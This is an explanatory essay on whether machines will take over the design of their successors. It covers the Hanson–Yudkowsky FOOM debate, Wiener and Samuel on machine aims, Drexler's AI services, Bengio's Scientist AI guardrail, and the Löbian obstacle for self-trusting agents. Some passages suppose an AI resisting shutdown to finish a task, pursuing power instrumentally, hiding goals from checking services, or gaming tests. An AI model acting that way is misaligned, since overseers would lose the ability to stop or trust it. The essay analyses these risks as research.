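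Hanson replied with the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the computer's possibilities long before almost anyone else, and his tools were unusually good at improving one another. But the team never became radically productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

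Hanson thought past trends suggested that the world economy might start growing a hundred or a thousand times faster at some point in the next century, after a transition of several years. But he doubted that a single AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. If AI systems improve mostly by accumulating knowledge and small components, which developers can share or copy, the whole industry will advance together. One system could get far ahead only if it found a rapid series of deep insights into how to build minds. Even 20 insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it only about a million times more effective, which Hanson thought was far too little to take over the world.

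Yudkowsky believed that such insights matter most. Human brains resemble those of chimpanzees and are only about four times as large, yet people can do vastly more, so he thought modest changes in design can have huge effects. He also argued that Hanson's picture was not necessarily safe, because even if no AI got far ahead of the others, together they might leave people behind and easily agree to push them aside. Hanson answered that the AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to endanger those institutions by attacking people. The absence of a single dominant AI would therefore not by itself settle who makes the decisions.

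About 15 years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared their predictions with what had happened and judged that Hanson "probably does a little better". Progress had depended on huge amounts of compute, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's emphasis on clever design. But Hanson had admired Cyc, a project whose knowledge was entered by hand, whereas the most successful systems learned from data with fairly simple designs. Commenters on the post disagreed about many of the verdicts. The main dispute remains open because nobody has yet built a system that can improve itself without people.

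### The supply of problems

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, a post from May 2026, Tom Reed accepts that machines may take over AI research but doubts that this would quickly make them superhuman at everything else.

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and this applies to AI systems too.
2. AI companies do not have the data their systems would need to practise most tasks.
3. Better learning methods cannot make up for this, because in most cases the data does not exist.
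4. Simulations cannot supply it either.
5. The data will therefore appear only as AI goes to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed distinguishes descriptions of a task from records of someone doing it. Programming is unusual because the code that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains mainly advice and commentary, and learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has much useful data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

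Reed makes two arguments against simulation. The first is that automated researchers confined to a data centre would have to measure their progress with tests, which are imperfect. On one coding benchmark, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an isolated AI to improve its scores more than its abilities. He also argues, with less confidence, that some information does not exist until people act. A company learns what its customers want by selling them things, and no simulator can provide this information in advance.

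One objection is that automated researchers might invent a method that lets machines learn as they go, as people do in unfamiliar situations. Reed answers that these researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one. His answer depends largely on how far skill in one field carries over to others. He thinks recent training methods have mostly added abilities one at a time, but he calls his claim about missing data partly a guess.

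Reed's argument does little to show that machines could not take over design, because much of AI research is programming, which machines can practise. It is a stronger objection to the prediction that such a takeover would soon give machines the practical abilities they would need to escape human control. Even then, it applies best to a system cut off from the world, whereas AI companies already sell their products and can learn from how customers use them. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, makes the related argument on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

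### What people might still have to do

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense" in an email to Live Science. In one experiment of this kind, an AI system called A-Evolve-Training tried out ways to train a language model and used the results to plan its next attempts, modestly improving the model's test scores over four rounds. Bentley pointed out that programs which improve through feedback have existed for decades. To improve itself recursively, he said, a system would also have to enhance its training and its hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

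These requirements are not equally convincing. A-Evolve-Training and AlphaEvolve have already improved parts of the training process, but only within limits people set. Better hardware would help, but software can improve without new chips. A machine that relied on people to make its chips could still design its successor entirely by itself, just as an architect can design a house without making the bricks. The need for real-world testing is harder to dismiss, for the reasons Reed gives.

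Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on black holes, expects that for the foreseeable future people will still supply the new ideas and fundamental design changes behind major advances in AI. He wrote in October 2026, shortly after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated by AI. In September the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, on which as many as 10,000 agents had reportedly worked. Klainerman considers such results impressive, though he notes that mathematicians still have to check many of the claims. He says that in established fields people have already formulated the questions and developed most of the concepts, and he thinks it is more creative to invent new concepts and decide which questions matter.

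AI systems pursue objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. Klainerman asks what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics, since the greatest advances changed the framework in which scientists worked. He also compares self-improving AI with attempts to create life in the lab. Chemists have reproduced many of the components of a cell, but not a system that sustains itself and evolves without their help. He argues that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is similarly far from a self-sustaining process.

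One weakness of the comparison with life is that chemists have to assemble a whole working system before it can sustain itself, whereas AI research already works, and machines can replace people in it one task at a time. The question about objectives is also less decisive than it looks, because natural selection produced people who discovered calculus even though it did not select for calculus. Not all mathematicians share Klainerman's view. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July of that year that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs.

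How much Klainerman's argument matters for AI design also depends on where progress in AI comes from. If progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs, people may remain essential for a long time. If Hanson is right that it comes mostly from many small improvements, machines could take over most of the work without ever inventing anything comparable to calculus. Machines would not have fully taken over design, because people would still contribute an occasional major idea, but people would have a much smaller part in it.

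### Slower forecasts

AI researchers have often expected human-level AI only around the middle of the century. Thorstad cites two surveys from 2016. The median respondent in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100. The median in Müller and Bostrom's survey was a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Walsh's estimate from the same year implies a date between 2046 and 2056.

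These forecasts are ten years old and don't account for progress since then. Thorstad also notes that the answers Grace and colleagues received depended somewhat on how they framed the question. Klainerman, writing in October 2026, still doubts that general AI will arrive soon, but he gives no date. A machine could take over AI research long before it matched most lawyers, teachers and managers, so a late date for human-level AI does not directly contradict predictions that AI will soon design its successors.

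## The case that machines remain tools

People who think machines will remain tools can accept either an early or a late date for automated AI research, because their claim is about who makes the decisions. Some argue that machines cannot have aims of their own. Others argue that machines don't need aims, because people can get all the useful work from systems that have none. Still others expect people to keep the important decisions for themselves, whatever the machines are like. These claims are independent. For example, building a machine with aims of its own would refute the first claim, but people might still have no need for such machines.

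### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

The claim that machines cannot have aims usually starts from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. In these notes, reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, she warned against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths, and its job was to help people use what they already knew.

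She thought the engine could produce results that nobody had worked out, as long as its users knew the series of operations. Her example was the moon's irregular motion. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients to describe it, and only 101 of these agreed exactly from one calculation to another. The engine would have removed the errors of arithmetic. She also imagined people inventing mathematical laws at random and setting the engine to work on them, which might give results that nobody would otherwise have thought to look for. She expected this to be little more than "a kind of philosophical amusement".

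The Analytical Engine would play no part in choosing the question, which is the important point for the tool view. People could order it to switch processes when a certain condition arose, but they would also have to specify the condition. This is a fair description of the engine, but it is not an argument about every possible machine, and Lovelace did not present it as one. Whether a program can exceed what people put into it is a separate dispute.

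### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief led people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

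Wiener's main example was a program for playing checkers. The simplest kind of program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews earlier games and works out which weights would have fitted the wins best. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could clearly beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but not their weights and could not foresee the program's tactics. He concluded that these machines had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

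Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they built, but they may understand it too late. A driver who reacts slowly may hit the wall even though the brakes work perfectly. Wiener imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximizes production. By the time the owner learns that the factory should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted him. An off switch is therefore useful only if people know in time that they should use it.

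Wiener also warned that a machine might carry out an order literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener feared a military version of this, in which a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points under badly written rules even if the country did not survive. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

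Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves in Rome must have directed their masters rather than obeyed them. This comparison goes further than his other examples because a slave, unlike the bottle factory, has wishes of his own.

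### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written a well-known checkers program of the kind Wiener described, but he drew the opposite conclusion from it. In his reply, published in *Science* that September and excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he said that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has gone into a machine comes out of it. Its apparent intentions, in his view, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

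Samuel used the idea of subsidiary intentions to explain his own program. He wanted it to win. The program learned that one kind of position was worth more than another, which Samuel had not known in advance. But it played for those positions only because he had programmed it to win and specified how it should learn from its games. On his account, a machine can surprise and even outplay its maker without wanting anything. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

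Samuel still held this view two decades later. In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that he expected computers to enter many fields that Wiener had thought closed to them. He nevertheless accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and said it was a disservice to blame the computer for human failings. He also pointed out that Wiener had once agreed with him, writing in 1952 that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, not from any independent will. Samuel thought this was still true of much more powerful computers, and expected machines to gain a great deal of skill without gaining aims.

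The two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel's reply works against the slave comparison, because it gives a reason to doubt that a machine would resist its owner out of a desire of its own. It does not answer the bottle factory example. The machine there has no purpose except the owner's, to produce as many bottles as possible, and pursuing that purpose ruins him. Samuel could reply that the owner should have given better instructions. Wiener would agree, but he doubted that people could always see what was wrong with their instructions before the damage was done.

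Samuel's dilemma about the will is also weaker than he thought. Many people accept that human actions have mechanical causes and don't conclude that the will is an illusion. Chalmers's argument for human-level AI, for instance, assumes that the brain is a machine. If people can have aims although their brains follow physical laws, the fact that a computer follows rules doesn't show that it has no aims. Anyone who thinks it has none would have to say what else an aim requires.

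Another problem is that programmers no longer specify most of the rules. In Samuel's program, a person chose the factors and the program adjusted their weights. In a modern neural network, people choose the training procedure and the data, and training produces the rest. If everything that results still counts as a subsidiary intention of the programmers, the term covers aims that they never considered, cannot find in the network and might strongly reject. Calling an aim a subsidiary intention then no longer gives much reason to expect that the machine will do what they want.

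### Needs and interests

*Partners of Humans* (Aleksander, 2017) gives a different reason why machines lack aims. Igor Aleksander, an engineer who works on artificial consciousness, is willing to ascribe cognition to machines, and even an artificial form of consciousness. But he argues that they would still perform only "algorithmic" tasks, while conscious humans also have "life-need" tasks. For example, a person looks for food because living things have to eat, but a machine can plan a meal without any such need.

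Aleksander therefore thinks that predictions of a serious threat to humanity rest on a category error, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle's example was a visitor who sees all the colleges and libraries of a university and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. In Aleksander's view, people who fear machines make a similar mistake when they assume that a machine skilled at tasks also has the needs of a living being.

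This point usefully corrects stories in which machines become ambitious simply because they have become clever. But behaviour that looks like self-preservation need not come from a need. Suppose a company tells a system to keep a factory running at full output for a year. The system cannot do this if somebody switches it off in March. If it plans well, it may find that preventing the shutdown helps it do the task, unless somebody has ruled that out. It could do this without any fear of death or instinct to survive. Samuel would presumably call its resistance a subsidiary intention, but the system would still be hard to turn off.

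Amigud (2024), in *The Age of the Intelligent Machine*, bases his argument on society rather than biology. He says that every machine has an inventor, an owner and a purpose, so technology will always be a proxy for human interests. He compares its development to a ball dropping through a board of pegs. The ball may bounce left or right, but gravity always pulls it down, and a society's moral, economic and political assumptions pull technology along in the same way. He accepts that AI systems have more freedom than older machines to find new ways of reaching a goal, but thinks somebody still has to supply the goal.

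Amigud also thinks that people who warn about rogue AI fail to explain where its ambitions would come from. Nick Bostrom, whose model of an intelligence explosion Thorstad criticized, holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Amigud argues that, if so, a superintelligent machine might just as well gamble online, write books or destroy itself as seek power.

The problem with this argument is that the pursuit of power isn't just one of countless equally likely outcomes, because power is useful for many different goals. A machine whose only goal was to gamble would do better with more money and computers, and one whose goal was to write books would need to keep running. Most machines still might not try to seize power, since many goals are modest and some would be easier to reach by cooperating with people.

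Amigud doubts that a singularity is possible. He argues that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them, and that people must decide which of the conflicting claims in the training data are true. He would call a machine superintelligent only if it outperformed the whole human race, past, present and future, so a single new idea that people had and the machine did not would disqualify it. This standard is far stricter than a takeover of design requires, because a system could do all the work of an AI laboratory without anticipating every idea people will ever have.

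Amigud worries mainly about people, since he expects each AI system to serve the interests of those who design and own it. He notes that those who say "we have AI" confuse using it with controlling it. Robert Fano, a computer scientist at MIT, made a related point in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1960s magazine feature that includes an interview with Wiener. Fano compared the computer to a knife, which is a tool for eating and can also be a weapon, and said that whoever misused it would be at fault. If Fano and Amigud are right, machines will never take over decisions, though a few owners might take that power away from everyone else.

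Amigud ends by asking whether people should consider replacing democracy with "algocracy" and letting superintelligent machines run society. His question shows a gap in the claim that machines cannot have aims, because a machine without aims could still make the decisions if people let it.

The claim that machines remain tools is reassuring about control only if two things are true. First, having an aim must require something no machine can have, such as a will or the needs of a living body. Second, a machine without it must be unable to act against people's wishes in ways they cannot stop. Samuel, Aleksander and Amigud argue for the first, with varying success. Wiener's examples count against the second, and none of them depends on whether a machine really wants anything.

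### AI research as a set of services

The claim that machines need not have aims avoids most of this dispute. Its defenders can accept that somebody could build a machine that pursues its own goals. They argue that people could have very capable AI, including AI that does AI research, without building such a machine.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought discussions of advanced AI had relied too much on the idea of a single agent that improves itself. Engineers mostly build systems to do particular jobs. Drexler called these systems services, and pointed out that a service normally has a bounded task and limited time and computing power to complete it. He called his model "Comprehensive AI Services".

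1. Researchers already divide AI development into separate tasks.
2. They automate these tasks one at a time. Each service takes an assignment, delivers a result and stops.
3. The results include better components and techniques, which developers use to build better services. Some of these are services for AI research, so the next round of research goes faster.
4. Eventually there are services that can develop a new service for almost any task on request. Together, the services can then do whatever a general intelligence could do, although no single one of them has to be able to do everything.

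Drexler separates recursive improvement from agency, while Good's picture of an ultraintelligent machine combined the two. In Drexler's account, the collection of tools improves recursively, but no system rewrites itself or tries to become more intelligent.

Drexler also argued that broad knowledge does not require broad aims. A very good translation system, for example, would need extensive knowledge of medicine, law and politics to translate documents on these subjects, but its only task would still be translation, however much its knowledge grew.

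An invented example shows how such services could design a successor. A laboratory has a translation model and wants a new one that is just as accurate but costs half as much to run. It allows three months and 2.2 million chip-hours for the project, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing yet | What the new model is for, and the limits on time and compute |
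| Ideas | One service reads the records of earlier experiments, proposes 40 changes and stops | Nothing |
| Experiments | A second service trains two small networks for each change, one with it and one without, at 1,000 chip-hours each. A separately built service checks the results for mistakes | Nothing |
| Plan | A planning service combines the best changes into three complete designs and estimates the cost and accuracy of each | Which design to build, if any |
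| Code and data | Several services write the training software, test it and assemble the texts | Which data the services may use |
| Training | The software trains the chosen design, using 2 million chip-hours | Whether to start the run |
| Testing | Other services measure accuracy and look for dangerous behaviour | How much risk is acceptable |
| Release | A service puts the model into use once it has approval | Whether to release the model, and whether the research services may use it |

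The small experiments use 80,000 chip-hours, so the whole project stays within its limit. People contribute no technical ideas, write no code and run no tests, so machines have taken over the design. But people still choose the goal, and they can refuse to start the expensive training run or keep the new model out of use. If they let the research services use the new model, the next project starts with better tools.

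People also make no decision about any of the 40 experiments. Drexler thought that human oversight need not slow research down much, because a small network that a service trains and then discards has little effect on the outside world. People can therefore let most basic research run at machine speed and concentrate on what they put into use. This partly answers the worry that human review would become the slowest part of the work, although people would still need time to judge the finished model.

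The weak point is that the bounds may not limit a service much. A service that proposes 40 changes has a clear end to its job. A service told to "run this research programme for a year and spend the budget as you see fit" also has a fixed budget and a deadline, but it would effectively be an agent. AI companies already use agents to write code. Drexler thought that people could do without agents for most purposes, and that they could use powerful services to protect themselves against any agents somebody might still build.

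The model also depends on services that can check each other. In 2019 developers trained many AI systems for one task at a time. Today a laboratory might use the same large language model to propose changes, write the code and test the result, with different instructions for each job. If that language model has a blind spot, the checking service is likely to share it. If it has a hidden goal, as in the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe, dividing the work would make the goal harder to pursue but might not remove it. A laboratory could reduce this risk by using models with different training for different jobs, which would cost more.

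### A system that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, has proposed a system with no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They think an intelligent system becomes dangerous when it also has goals and the means to act on them, so their "Scientist AI" is meant to have only the intelligence. They compare it to a scientist who tries to understand the world and has no stake in what happens in it.

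Bengio and colleagues fear that the usual training can teach a chatbot to pursue goals, because it learns to imitate people, who have goals, and may be rewarded for flattery or deception. The Scientist AI would instead learn to explain its data. If the data included a claim that a drug is harmless, the system would look for reasons why somebody might have written it, rather than learn to repeat it. The drug might really be harmless, or the writer might have been selling it.

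The design has two main parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the observations and estimates how probable each is. An inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. Suppose a researcher asks whether a new training method will work on a large network. One theory, with a probability of 70%, gives the method a 90% chance of success. A rival theory, with a probability of 30%, gives it a 20% chance. The system should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%. This accounts for the possibility that the rival theory is right, which the system would ignore if it adopted the more probable theory and answered 90%.

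The system's task ends when it gives its answer. It doesn't carry out the experiment or try to make its prediction come true. Bengio and colleagues want it to have no lasting goals or built-in awareness of its own situation.

They suggest several uses for the Scientist AI. Researchers could ask it which theories fit the evidence and which experiments would help decide between them. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating, before each action, the probability that the action will cause serious harm. A separate program would block the action if that probability were above a limit set by people, such as one in a million. People would therefore decide how much risk to take, and the system would only estimate it. Finally, it could help researchers find out whether anyone can build safe superintelligent agents.

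The Scientist AI could contribute a lot to the design of a successor by predicting which network design will perform best and estimating the chance that the new system would behave badly. People, or simple programs under their direction, would run the experiments and feed the results back to it. The work would not proceed without people, even if they had no technical insight left to offer.

One objection is that the step from answers to actions is small. Somebody could ask the system which action is most likely to achieve a goal, have a program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The whole loop would be an agent, even though the question-answering part has no goals. Bengio and colleagues can reply that people would have to build this loop on purpose, and that the guardrail could check its actions too. The reply is reasonable, but it means that safety depends on how people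 use the system as well as on its design.

A prediction can also affect what it predicts. If a respected system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A training process that rewards only accuracy might come to favour self-fulfilling predictions, so the designers have to keep the system's answers from influencing the events they use to judge it. The 2025 paper set out a research plan and did not report a working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop one.

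Drexler and Bengio show that a system can, in principle, be very useful without having aims. Anyone predicting that machines will remain tools would also have to show that such systems can do nearly everything people want from agents at a similar cost, and that the limits on these systems hold in practice. Even this would not be enough if a few developers built agents anyway, and there is economic pressure to turn tools into agents.

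### Why people might keep the decisions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their argument does not rely on any particular design, and they think control requires neither drastic political measures nor a technical breakthrough. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades and through the choices of people and institutions.

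Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that forecasts often combine. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start using the products, and eventually whole industries reorganize their work around them. The later stages are slow. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had changed the layout of the buildings and the organization of the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially where mistakes can kill people. A new model may be ready in a few months, but a hospital still needs evidence that the model can choose treatments safely.

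They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People became powerful partly through intelligence and partly by building tools and institutions. A more capable AI system therefore gains power only to the extent that people connect it to things and let it act. AI could also increase the power of the people who try to control it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems without approving every action. Engineers already control machines that work faster than people do, using methods such as limiting a program's permissions, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, keeping records for auditors and installing devices that shut a system down automatically. As machines take over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their work specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. They compare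 this with factory work, where people once did most of the physical labour and now largely operate and monitor machines.

Companies would have their own reasons to keep control, because unreliable AI harms the business that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have tended to fall behind. They accept that such incentives do not work everywhere and that regulators have to help. This partly answers the argument that competition will force companies to hand over decisions to AI, since companies that do so too early can also lose ground to competitors.

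The argument does not rule out machines taking over the design of their successors. Machines could invent all the new methods while hospitals, banks and governments took years to decide which to use. The argument is weakest inside AI companies. An AI laboratory can use a new model for its own research almost at once and with little outside permission, and outsiders may not see the resulting mistakes. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit what the new systems do in the world, but it would not ensure that the people in the laboratory still direct its research.

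Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the scope of their claim. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. That November, they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with several forecasters who expect much faster progress, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Both sides agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if it could soon do nearly everything the best human professionals do, but they disagreed about how likely that was. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

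This makes the claim easier to test. It holds only if people can still understand enough to refuse what a machine recommends, if refusing does not disadvantage them so much that they stop doing it, and if both remain true as the machines get faster. The joint statement also recommended that AI systems not make important decisions or control critical systems, at least while nobody knows how to align them reliably. People would not need this recommendation if they were certain to keep those decisions anyway.

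## Can a machine design something more capable than itself?

Machines can take over the design of better successors only if some of them can design something more capable than themselves. This may seem impossible, because a designer apparently cannot put more into a product than the designer has. Lovelace took a similar view of the Analytical Engine, which she thought could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

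### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann took up this problem in the late 1940s. Manufactured machines made only things simpler than themselves, whereas living things reproduce and, over many generations, evolve into more complicated forms. He wanted to know whether a machine could do the same. Zhang and colleagues, who build on his work in their 2026 paper on introspection, describe his solution. He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it could pick up and join together. It has three working units and a tape:

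- a constructor, which builds any machine whose blueprint it receives;
- a copier, which duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it;
- a controller, which tells the other two what to do;
- a tape, which holds the blueprint of all three units.

When the machine reproduces, the controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint. The constructor follows one copy to build a new set of units. The controller then attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can repeat the process.

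Von Neumann's machine uses its tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as something to copy, so the blueprint on the tape never has to contain a description of itself. This avoids an apparent paradox, that a machine containing a complete picture of itself would also need a picture of that picture, and so on without end.

The offspring can also do more than the parent. Suppose the machine has a fourth unit with some further function, which the blueprint also describes. A random change to that part of the blueprint passes to all later generations and will occasionally make the unit more useful. A change to the other three units may leave a machine that cannot reproduce. It is therefore logically possible for a machine to produce something more complicated than itself. But the improvement in this example comes from chance and selection, so the example does not show that a machine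 could design such an improvement.

Von Neumann thought there was a critical size of "complication", by which he roughly meant "the potentiality to do things". Below that size, each generation of machines is simpler than the last, but above it machines can make others more complicated than themselves, and the process can become explosive. He connected this threshold with self-reproduction, but he never defined complication precisely, so the threshold remains a conjecture.

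### The informational objection

The constructor can build anything for which it has a blueprint, but something must first supply the blueprint for a better machine. A modern objection makes this point precise by measuring the information in a program. The algorithmic information in a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros contain very little because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly contain about a million bits because there is no shorter way to describe them.

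Suppose a program prints the code of its successor without any input or randomness. The program is then a description of the successor, so the successor's algorithmic information cannot exceed the program's length by more than a small constant that depends on the programming language. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) includes this among the arguments against recursive self-improvement.

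A long line of successors adds hardly any information. The first program and an instruction to run the design process a million times are enough to describe the millionth successor. Writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 bits for a million. After a million generations, the latest program could therefore contain only about 20 bits more than the first, plus a small overhead. Yampolskiy cites Mahoney's proof of such a limit and concludes that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

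The mathematics is correct, but algorithmic information does not measure ability. The coin tosses contain a lot of it but cannot do anything. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the opposite case, using tic-tac-toe and chess. A short program containing the rules can play either game perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end, assuming that each player always chooses the best move available. It finishes almost at once for tic-tac-toe, but for chess the calculation is far too long to carry out.

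AlphaZero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself, is a practical version of the same idea. Its makers supplied the rules, a learning procedure and a lot of compute. The trained network is a file of millions of numbers. If the random choices in training come from a fixed formula, the short training program fully describes that file, so training added almost no algorithmic information despite the file's size. The computation done during training still turned a beginner into a player that no human could beat.

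Yampolskiy also offers an informal proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of its method of solution, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" covers everything the program might do after any amount of rewriting. By that definition, a newborn can already do calculus if they will be able to learn it later. For design, the relevant measure is what a system can do with a given amount of time and resources, and a later version can surpass an earlier one on that measure.

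The objection does have force for questions of fact. The rules of chess settle every question about chess, so a closed program can work out the answers. But it cannot calculate which of two new drugs patients tolerate better unless its code already implies the answer. Hutter makes a related point about speed. An agent that thinks faster than its surroundings change gets fewer observations for each hour of thought. Its decisions become better reasoned but less informed, and there may be a limit to what it can extract from a given amount of information.

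AI laboratories' systems, however, learn from the outside world, through human writing, experiments and customers. A machine can design a successor that will know more than it does, because the successor can learn from the same data, or from new data, by a better method. The informational objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a machine sealed off from the world could learn everything about it, but not to doubt that machines can design more capable machines.

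Some tasks also leave no room for a better successor, because the present system already does them perfectly. The best possible tic-tac-toe program, for example, can only be made faster or more efficient. Hutter thinks intelligence in general might have such an upper limit, but he sees no good reason to suppose that people are close to it.

### The Gödel machine

A machine that can design a better successor also needs a way to check that the successor is better, or it may replace itself with something worse. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict test in 2003. His Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

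The self-improving machine runs two programs side by side, one that works on its ordinary task and one that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, surroundings, initial state and rewards. Its utility is its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

1. The proof searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than carrying on with the present program.
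2. A checker verifies the proof.
3. The machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine expects 100 units of reward if it keeps its current code and 103 if it switches to a rewrite now. The 100 already accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later. This is why Schmidhuber could prove that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available choice, as long as its axioms are consistent and it can express its utility formally. But consistent axioms can still misdescribe the machine's surroundings, in which case it may prove that a change is an improvement and then do worse.

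The greater difficulty is finding the proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that might benefit from a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that helps in one setting may cause confusion in another. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most such changes are beneficial. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version of the Gödel machine was not feasible until powerful language-model agents appeared, and the systems that followed no longer required proof.

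### Why a reasoner cannot certify its equal

Even with unlimited time to search for proofs, a machine that relies on them would have trouble trusting a successor that does the same. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and can express statements about its own proofs. For any statement P, Löb's theorem says:

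*If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.*

By Löb's theorem, a formal system T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that it proves anyway. Someone who trusts T would expect it to prove this for every P, since it means only that a proof of P can be relied on. But if T could prove it for the false statement 0 = 1, T would also prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

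This creates a problem for a machine that wants to build a successor.

1. The parent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. It cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, and would hardly need the successor if it could. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each action is safe.
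4. To conclude that these actions really will be safe, the parent needs the general principle that whatever T proves to be safe is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, T cannot supply this principle, except for actions that the parent can already prove safe.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the inability to establish this trust the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" agents build similar agents, which build more in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a formal model in which a simple agent of this kind cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites. An agent can justify trusting a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then the axioms get weaker with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but said that these only partly addressed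 the underlying puzzle.

Löb's theorem limits what a machine can prove about its successor, not what it can build. People routinely rely on colleagues whose reasoning they cannot prove sound. A machine could do the same if it accepted a high probability instead of a proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport develop this idea in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They show that an agent which chooses all its responses in advance has nothing to gain by rewriting itself, provided that its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks.

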